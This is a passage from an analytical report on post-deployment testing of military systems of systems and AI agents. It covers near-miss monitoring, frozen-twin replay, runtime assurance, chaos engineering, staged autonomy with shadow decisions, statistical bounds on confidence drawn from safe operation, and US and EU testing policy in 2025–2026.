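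Counting near misses helps even more, because there are more of them. Suppose there are ten near misses for every incident, a normal week has ten near misses, and the reviewers raise an alarm when a week reaches 20. False alarms then come about every 290 weeks. If the rate doubles, more than half of all weeks reach 20, and the reviewers detect the change in about two weeks on average. This assumes that near misses and incidents increase together, which the reviewers would have to check. The system must also count near misses automatically, because crews tend to report more of them after a bad accident, which would raise the count even if the danger hadn't changed.

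A fixed baseline eventually becomes out of date, so some monitors update it automatically. That can hide a slow decline. Suppose the network initially succeeds in 95% of missions, and that rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a week. A monitor compares each week with the average of the previous ten and raises an alarm at a difference of 3 points. The average lags 5.5 weeks behind, so the difference stays at about 0.55 points however long the decline continues. After a year the success rate is below 90%, and the monitor has probably raised no alarm. A comparison with the original 95% would reach the threshold after about 30 weeks. Richard and colleagues recommend using self-updating thresholds only to catch sudden changes, and pairing them with a fixed reference. A person can still replace the reference when the system has changed for good reasons, but should record the decision and keep the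 old baseline for comparison.

A sufficiently good monitor makes further testing nearly unnecessary for frequent failures, but it is slow to detect changes in rare ones. If the normal rate were one incident a year instead of one a week, the same cumulative-sum chart would need more than nine years to detect a doubling. A monitor also can't detect a weakness until the conditions that expose it occur. If jamming affects one mission in a thousand, it occurs about once every two weeks across the network, and ten jammed missions take 20 weeks. Testers can stage ten jammed engagements in a day or two and find the weakness before an enemy does. If an update has raised the failure rate under jamming from 5% to 50%, about five of the ten will fail instead of one or none.

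### From the alarm to the release

Suppose the network's near-miss count triggers an alarm. The commander first decides whether to restrict use during the investigation, and in this case orders crews to confirm targets by voice. The reviewers then use forensic analysis to diagnose the problem. They find that identifications have been arriving late in heavy traffic since the radar's last update, but this correlation doesn't establish that the update caused the delays.

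If the suspect constituent is an AI agent with memory, its owner can also replay some live inputs through the frozen twin that Richard and colleagues discuss. To interpret the result, the owner needs to know how often two runs of the same agent differ. If two runs of the twin differ on 4% of 500 inputs, and the agent in service differs from the twin on 10%, roughly six percentage points come from what the agent has accumulated. The owner can then copy parts of the agent's memory into the twin to see which parts cause the difference.

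This method has two limitations. First, the recorded inputs depend on what the agent in service observed. The watch-keeping agent that classified a vessel as a fishing boat never pointed a sensor at it, so the recording contains no reading that could lead the twin to a different conclusion. Second, an owner who rents a model cannot freeze it, and the provider may change the twin and the working agent together.

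The next step is to reproduce the failure in a mixed test environment, with the real software of both the radar and the battery, a trained crew and simulated traffic. The testers run the old and new radar versions under the same conditions. If identifications are late only with the new version, that version is the cause. The testers should also look for conditions in which the failure is frequent, because the retest after the repair will then need far fewer runs. If the failure occurs in one run out of five, there is only a 4% chance of 14 clean runs in a row when the repair hasn't worked. If it occurs in one run out of a thousand, the same confidence takes more than 3,000 clean runs.

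Correction may be as simple as returning the radar to its previous version. It is harder for agents with memory, because a false belief can spread. Deleting the entry about the fishing boat does not change a summary the agent has already sent to another agent, or a patrol plan based on that summary. Richard and colleagues therefore divide correction into three abilities: deciding which of several conflicting entries is valid, getting the correction to everything that depends on the wrong entry, and restoring a known baseline without discarding everything the agent has learned. The second is still a weakness of the methods they review, since copies can keep causing damage until the correction reaches them.

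The retest has to cover more than the original failure. Lanus and colleagues include this in a model of testing for networks of autonomous agents. The model adds a phase to the usual sequence of design and testing, and this phase lasts as long as the system operates. Its results feed back into both the system in service and the next one in development. When a change of mission requires new software, for example, testers repeat all earlier tests relevant to the change and add new ones. Porter and colleagues advise against systems that learn continuously during operations. They prefer that systems save new experiences for periodic retraining, which people can supervise and test. If someone insists on continuous learning, they suggest three levels of recertification: simple checks that each military unit runs often, more detailed checks that an expert runs less often, and formal tests whenever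 the whole fleet receives an upgrade.

Frequent small retests also make faults easier to diagnose. Fisher, Jimenez and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Integration Test and Evaluation Concept of Operations*, argue that risk builds up between integration tests, and want engineers to "integrate and test early, small, and often" during development. Similar reasoning applies after deployment. If a network receives 49 updates a year and its owners retest it every three months, each retest covers about 12 updates. If the retest fails, any of those 12 updates could have caused the fault, or any of 66 pairs if the fault requires a combination of two.

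Release requires a separate decision after the system passes the retest. The person making it needs to know whether the versions in the test environment are still in service, since another update may have arrived in the meantime. The commander then lifts the restriction, the reviewers set a new baseline, and the radar's owner keeps the previous version ready in case the alarm returns.

### Limits that the system enforces at once

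Some dangers arise too quickly to wait for a weekly review. Runtime assurance handles them with a simple monitor that can override the complex software, like the watchdog aboard the test aircraft in Maryland. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" whose responses range from an alert to a recovery manoeuvre or a safe shutdown. The monitor checks the system's condition and behaviour rather than the reasoning behind them, so it can protect people from software that nobody fully understands. But it uses computing power and needs its own testing, and its limits are hard to define when safety depends on many quantities at once.

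In a system of systems, the information needed to judge whether an action is safe may be held by a system with a different owner. A monitor on the battery can block firing at any aircraft the radar has identified as friendly, but it does not help if the identification arrives late. A stricter monitor could block firing until the identification arrives. This would protect friendly aircraft but let an enemy stop the battery from firing by jamming the link. Engineers cannot choose between these rules on technical grounds alone, because the choice depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky and how heavy an attack the commander expects. It therefore belongs in the concept of operations, perhaps with one rule for each phase of a campaign.

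Every override should also be recorded. If the monitor stopped the battery from firing once last month and three times this month, something may have changed, even though nobody was hurt. The owner can therefore count overrides as near misses, but should not treat them as proof that all is well.

### Injecting faults into running services

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing faults in a service while customers are using it. Engineers at Netflix developed it around 2010, when the company was moving to computers rented from Amazon that could disappear without notice. Their program Chaos Monkey shut down randomly chosen machines during working hours, when people were there to respond. Later they practised for the loss of an entire region of Amazon's data centres.

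An experiment begins with a measure of normal service. Netflix uses the number of videos that customers start each second. The engineers state a hypothesis, for example that this number will not change if the service that remembers where each viewer stopped becomes slow. They then inject the fault for a small group of customers and compare it with an equally large group without the fault. They also set software to end the experiment if the two groups differ too much.

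Suppose customers start 10,000 videos a second and each group contains 1% of them. Each group should start about 6,000 videos in a minute, and chance makes the difference between the groups vary by about 110. If the fault prevents 5% of starts in one group, the difference is about 300, large enough to notice within that minute. By then the experiment has caused about 300 failed starts out of 600,000 across the service.

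Engineers who use the method have found backup systems that did not take over, and programs that gave up on a request before a retry could succeed. In September 2015, one of Amazon's database services failed in its Virginia region and disrupted many websites. Netflix reported that its own service was disrupted only briefly because its engineers moved customers to other regions, as they had practised. This is one company's account of a single outage, with no comparison case, but it illustrates what the practice is for.

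A stop rule works only if the service recovers once the fault is gone, but a service does not recover this way after a metastable failure like the one at Twitter. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the experimental group on separate machines, so that its repeated requests cannot overload the machines serving everyone else.

### Where a failed experiment can injure people

A failed experiment at Netflix usually means that some people have to press play again, whereas one on a live air-defence network could bring down a friendly aircraft. Suppose testers delay identifications in a mixed environment 300 times and no crew fires at a friendly aircraft. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A video service could go ahead with a live experiment on that evidence, but nobody should do so with armed missiles and real aircraft. A live experiment would also have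 no control group, because the country has only one network, and a stop rule could not call back a missile that had already been fired.

Even so, parts of the method transfer. American hospitals run their emergency generators under load every month, so they regularly practise losing mains power while patients are in the building. They can do this because staff are standing by and mains power is normally still available if the generator fails. Airlines, by contrast, practise engine failures in simulators, after crews died practising them in real aircraft. Both follow the principle that a team may inject a fault into live operation if it can reverse the worst likely result in time, and should otherwise use a simulator.

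In the air-defence network, testers could therefore cut a data link in peacetime, while the launchers are physically locked, and watch whether the crews notice and switch to voice. They could not safely do this on a night when an attack is possible. They would also have to assume that an adversary is watching and may learn which link matters most. They should use the mixed environment to test faults that could lead to a shooting. In every case, they can still write down a hypothesis, limit the exposure and agree on a stop rule, all of which take very little effort.

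### Exercises and separate owners

Regular exercises, in which armed forces may say they already test their systems together, cannot replace more controlled tests. Porter and colleagues want a regular joint exercise for autonomous systems to spot odd behaviour and to check whether simulations predict what happens. They would leave diagnosis to controlled tests, because so many systems take part in the exercise that testers cannot plan individual encounters, and so much varies at once that it is nearly impossible to find out why a particular system behaved as it did. The exercise is useful only if the systems record what they do.

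An exercise also achieves little if nobody has to act on what it reveals. Many exercises exposed the Patriot's faulty identification system without leading to a repair, perhaps because no official had both the duty and the money to respond.

Porter and colleagues foresee disputes over this duty. If an Air Force system causes an Army system to malfunction, each service will want the other to fix the problem. New systems are currently expected to adapt to old ones, although changing the old one may sometimes be easier. Porter and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon at least decide in advance who settles such cases, and that it consider a joint organisation to test for emergent behaviour. Central testing would also avoid duplication. If each of 12 owners tested its own system with the other 11, they would test every pair twice, for a total of 132 tests.

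The most practical difficulty is that separate owners may refuse to pool their data, but they need to share very little to detect a change. Suppose ten owners each carry out 50 of the 500 weekly missions. An owner that sees only a tenth of the incidents would need about 94 weeks on average to detect a doubled rate with an equivalent chart. The first of the ten to detect it would take less time, but still much longer than the 9.4 weeks needed if all ten send one number a week to a common reviewer. Owners can also keep their data and share only their answers to a question, as several airlines did with the misunderstood TCAS instruction.

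Diagnosing a fault takes more than two weekly totals, because a late identification shows up only when someone compares the radar's log with the battery's. The owners could agree in advance to share a small record, such as the time and identity of each message that crosses between them, and keep everything else private unless there is an incident. Even competitors have accepted such an arrangement in civil aviation. Since 2007, American airlines have contributed flight data to a safety programme of their regulator, in which the research organisation MITRE analyses the data with identifying details removed. The airlines had strong reasons to join, since they share airspace and have the same regulator.

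A virtual system of systems has no such regulator. The owner of one AI agent cannot require the makers of the others to keep logs. The owner can still record its own side of every exchange, send the other agents the same test questions at regular intervals, and stop using one whose answers have changed too much. That decision is easier if a person already has the authority to make it and has practised working without the agent.

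## The decision to deploy when testing continues afterwards

A good plan for recording, review and retests does not settle whether to deploy the system. Someone could accept every premise of the argument for continued testing and still conclude that a system with so many untested behaviours should stay out of use, or that people should use it only for the tasks the tests covered.

### Three conclusions from the same premises

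The premises support only the conclusion that testing must continue if people use the system. Whether they should use it depends on the losses from using it and from not using it, as in Kometer and colleagues' decision scheme.

Suppose the air-defence network is ready to fire automatically, and its testers think there is a 70% chance that it is sound. In a year of war, it would save 10 lives by stopping missiles. If it is flawed, it would also kill 30 people by shooting at friendly aircraft. If crews confirm every target first, the network reacts more slowly and saves 6 lives, but the flaw kills only 3. These are the net lives saved in the first year:

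| Choice | If sound | If flawed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy with crews confirming targets | 6 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Deploy fully and stop testing | 10 | −20 | 1.0 |
| Deploy fully, with tests that expose the flaw after three months | 10 | −5 | 5.5 |

Continued testing makes full deployment the best choice here, but only by a small margin. If the tests took six months to expose the flaw, full deployment would save 4 lives on average and the narrower role would be better. In peacetime there are no missiles to stop, so automatic firing can only take lives and should stay switched off. The choice therefore depends on how much harm waiting would do, how much damage a flaw can do, and how quickly someone would find the flaw and stop it.

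Limiting a system to a narrower role rarely makes later testing unnecessary, because updates keep arriving and crews find new uses for equipment, as they did with the GBU-12 bomb. A narrower role can replace continued testing only if someone can keep both the role and the configuration fixed. No one can simply withhold a virtual system of systems from deployment, because its constituents go into use one by one and each owner can only decide whether to connect their own.

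### Starting with the least dangerous task

A narrower role can also be the first stage of a wider one. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly, Porter and colleagues recommend "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding". They take the idea from the training of hospital doctors, who begin with low-risk tasks under supervision and say what they would do in harder cases. A military system would go through similar steps:

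1. Developers build all its capabilities, but testers certify only the least risky useful one, and the armed forces deploy the system for that task alone.
2. During real missions, the system records what it would have done with its riskier capabilities, without doing it.
3. Evaluators judge these "shadow" decisions. If they are good enough, the system may use the next capability, with a person approving each use.
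4. Supervision decreases as the record grows, and the process repeats with the next capability.

In Porter and colleagues' example, an autonomous fighter at first flies only reconnaissance while recording when it would have made an electronic attack.

Recording shadow decisions is an easy way to gather evidence without endangering anyone. If the air-defence network carries out 500 missions a week and the firing software never chooses to shoot at a friendly aircraft in six weeks, or 3,000 missions, then by the rule of three the rate of such mistakes is below 0.1% per mission, with about 95% confidence. But the method tests a system's decisions much better than its interactions with other constituents, because nobody reacts to a shot that the battery did not fire.

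Supervision has limits too, because it works only if a person can understand the decision and intervene in time. Porter and colleagues also warn that a certified capability may need retesting if developers change another part of the software that affects it.

### How much a clean record should count

Staged deployment uses safe operation at one stage to justify the next. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how strong that justification is. Their examples involve self-driving vehicles, but the mathematics also applies to missions.

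Let P be the owner's confidence, before operation begins, that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. Otherwise it fails with some unknown probability q on each mission. If missions are independent and q stays the same, then after n missions without a mishap the probability that the next m will also have none is

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Nobody knows q, so Bishop and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumption about it. A very high q is hard to reconcile with a clean record, and a very low one would cause few mishaps, so the worst value lies in between. The resulting lower bound on R depends only on P and the ratio m/n. For 95% confidence in further operation without a mishap, the owner needs the following prior confidence:

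| Further operation, as a multiple of the clean record | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Suppose the network's owners think there is a 50% chance that it has no dangerous fault. Before any operation, the chance that the first 1,000 missions will pass without a mishap is then at least 50%. After 1,000 clean missions, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is at least 83%, and after 5,000 clean missions it is at least 95%. However, an owner who wants 95% confidence that the network will run without a mishap for 100 times as long as it already has must have been almost that confident from the start that it had no dangerous fault.

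A growing fleet uses up its permitted operation faster. In one worked case, five vehicles operate for 24 months in a restricted setting, such as a mine, and prior confidence is 92%. Their 120 vehicle-months of operation support another 600, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If the maker then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 in about 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, they will last more than 15 months. A regulator can therefore limit the risk by limiting how fast the fleet grows.

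Because no one can credibly claim that a car for public roads is free of dangerous faults, Bishop and colleagues rely instead, for the first months of testing, on confidence that its accident rate is very low. Given 80% confidence that the rate is at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, a period of accident-free operation supports three times as much further operation at 90% confidence. One car could run for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If accident-free, those 13 car-months would support another 39 car-months, or 4.3 more months for the nine cars.

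This approximation fails as the distance grows, because even an acceptably safe fleet eventually has an accident. The method cannot yet handle this. In the method's simplest form, one accident proves that the system has a fault, and all the accumulated confidence disappears.

### What an update does to the gain

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The network of 12 constituents receives an update every seven and a half days on average, or about every 530 missions. If each update resets the count to zero, the record typically reaches only 530 missions before the next update. With even prior odds, that supports about 106 further missions at 95% confidence, or roughly a day and a half of operation. The prior odds also need a new justification after each update, because the update may have introduced a fault.

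Owners can keep the old record if they show that an update has not made the system less safe. Counting the old missions as missions of the new version can then only make the new version look less safe than it is. But usually nobody can be certain that an update is harmless. If each of the 49 updates a year had a 99% chance of being harmless, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were harmless would be only 61%.

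More recent methods include some of this uncertainty in the calculation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that uses evidence from operation before a change to strengthen claims about the changed system while new data are still scarce. These methods concern vehicles that change over time. In a system of systems, each owner would have to argue that its update was harmless to the other owners' constituent systems as well as its own.

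### Who bears the risk in the meantime

A promise to test later can become an excuse for weak testing before deployment. A developer who is late and over budget gains by releasing the system before testing is complete, and can describe the missing tests as the next phase. If the system then fails, it may hurt users who had no choice of equipment, or bystanders who did not know a test was under way.

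*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk about self-driving vehicles, applies this objection to bootstrapping, the method of using mishap-free driving to justify more driving. It argues that the method exposes other road users to undue risk, even if the developer starts out believing that the vehicle is probably perfect, and that releasing updates gradually has the same fault.

The mathematics partly supports the objection. With even prior odds, each stage can offer 95% confidence while the chance of an eventual mishap is still as high as 50%. Operating without a mishap makes the owner more confident without making the system safer. If the system has a dangerous fault, the owner may first learn of it from an accident.

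No available procedure removes this risk before release. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that even thorough and costly approval can be badly wrong, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant. A system that enters service after a supposedly final approval also exposes bystanders to untested behaviour, and fewer people are looking for it. Later testing therefore protects bystanders as long as it adds to the earlier tests, but the objection is correct if it replaces them.

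Four conditions help distinguish the two cases. There must be a minimum amount of testing before release, and a reasonable rule is that nobody may postpone a test that could be done without endangering anyone. For example, testers can use a real crew and simulated aircraft to check whether late identifications lead to a shooting. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* proposes basing confidence on the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe, instead of on distance driven. Presumably a near miss that contradicted the argument could then halt the expansion before anyone was hurt.

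Deployment must also limit exposure by restricting the number of missions, the places and the people nearby. Someone must have the power to stop the system and must have practised working without it. In the wartime example, the benefit of full deployment falls from 5.5 lives to 1 if the flaw stays in the deployed system all year.

Finally, a named person must own the remaining risk, and should not be the person rewarded for early delivery. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely in the Pentagon's AI office, proposes something close to this for the American military. The people responsible accept the remaining risks at explicit approval gates. Approval also depends on later work, including new checks at intervals or after particular events, so an owner who stopped this work would lose the basis for the approval.

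These conditions limit the harm bystanders can suffer, but they do not mean that bystanders have consented to the risk. The argument for early deployment is therefore stronger when bystanders also benefit from the system, as residents under missile attack do, than when only its maker benefits.

### American military policy

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that the 2012 version relied on rigorous verification and realistic testing to make sure such weapons work properly. It also required new tests when a weapon changed after its initial operational test, beginning with regression tests to check that the critical safety features still worked. The 2023 revision kept this requirement.

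This obligation to continue testing applies to weapons. In a network, however, an update to a radar may make a weapon dangerous, and the owner may not think of the radar as part of a weapon.

The directive is under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Defense Secretary how he would reduce the risk if the revision compressed testing, and also raised the danger to allied forces (Gallego, 2026). In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing about what the update should contain.

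Congress may impose its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. Leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating the final defence bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

The Pentagon has cut the office that independently checks operational tests. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 27 May 2025, reduced it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Hegseth wrote that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed deployment, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office had been authorised to employ 126 civilians,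 although Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that 82 were working there.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case of this.

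Hegseth defended faster deployment in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, because troops who wait for a better weapon may die waiting. But it works only if someone finds the faults after deployment, and the test office is one of the bodies that would have to find them. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will cost far more than the cut to the office saves. The saving is about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget proposed for 2027, so preventing one failure in a large programme could outweigh it.

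The newest policy relies more openly on evidence from use. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command. He plans to establish the command by October 2027, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In a letter of 19 October, reported by the trade news site MeriTalk, the project's leaders wrote, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the new command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

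Tying money to performance gives makers a good reason to care what happens after delivery. But combat is a poor place to discover a fault that a test range could have revealed, and it produces small samples. If a system completes ten combat missions without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Under the letter's plan, each regional command would also assemble its own mix of systems, so a good record in Europe may be weak evidence of how a different mix will perform in the Pacific. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. Whether the project becomes staged deployment or an excuse for weak testing will depend largely on what its leaders require before a system first goes into combat.

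### Civil rules that bind makers after release

Civil regulators have tried to control later changes without demanding a complete new approval for each one. Since 2022, American law has let the maker of a medical device submit a plan for future changes with its application. The plan describes each kind of change, the tests it must pass, and its likely benefits and risks. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the maker can release any change that fits it without a new application.

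Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the program still detects 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. Using it to look for tumours would need a new application to the regulator. The advantage is that the maker and the regulator agree on the pass mark before an update is ready for release.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. These duties do not apply yet, and the Act exempts purely military systems. The Act also allows for changes that the maker described in advance, so the two regimes overlap.

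In a system of systems, the American plan handles the maker's intended changes well but can miss changes that come from neighbouring systems. European monitoring could catch those, but only after people have been exposed to them. The Act asks makers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but they may be unable to get the other makers' data. In driving, Bishop and colleagues point to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products under which makers update the safety case with feedback from operation.

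The air-defence network could use both approaches. The radar's owner could have advance permission to deploy updates that keep identification delays below half a second in a fixed set of tests with the battery's real software. Both owners would still have to report late identifications in service, because the tests might not include the traffic that causes them.

### Paying for the data and protecting it

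All these duties require data that the maker may control. Porter and colleagues want testers to have rights to a system's decision-making software, its learning processes and the data it generates. They report that proprietary claims have already made several otherwise transparent systems black boxes to testers. A buyer has little bargaining power after deployment, so the first contract should include these rights, a price for retests and a duty to keep old versions available.

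A legal right to data does not guarantee that officials can get it in practice. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that Air Force officials struggled to get timely data on the new T-7A training aircraft, and that cybersecurity requirements made large files hard to transfer. Sending the 3.6 terabytes recorded each week in the earlier example would take 80 hours at 100 megabits a second, not counting any security checks.

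The same GAO review recommended iterative testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully accepted 7 of its 13 recommendations. The Navy rejected one that called for test plans to include agreements on how to get regular feedback from users. In its later review of the test office, GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for digital test data instead of relying on one that a contractor manages.

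Security can also limit who sees the results. In 2026 the test office removed its reports from public view, and readers now need a Defense Department access card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, and continued testing strengthens it, because a current list of faults is more useful to an enemy than an old report.

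In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the law requires the test office to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified report. Such a version could state that a fault exists, how serious it is and whether anyone has repaired it, but leave out the conditions that trigger it. The other owners in a network also need to know those conditions, because the radar's owner cannot repair a delay that only the battery's owner is allowed to know about.
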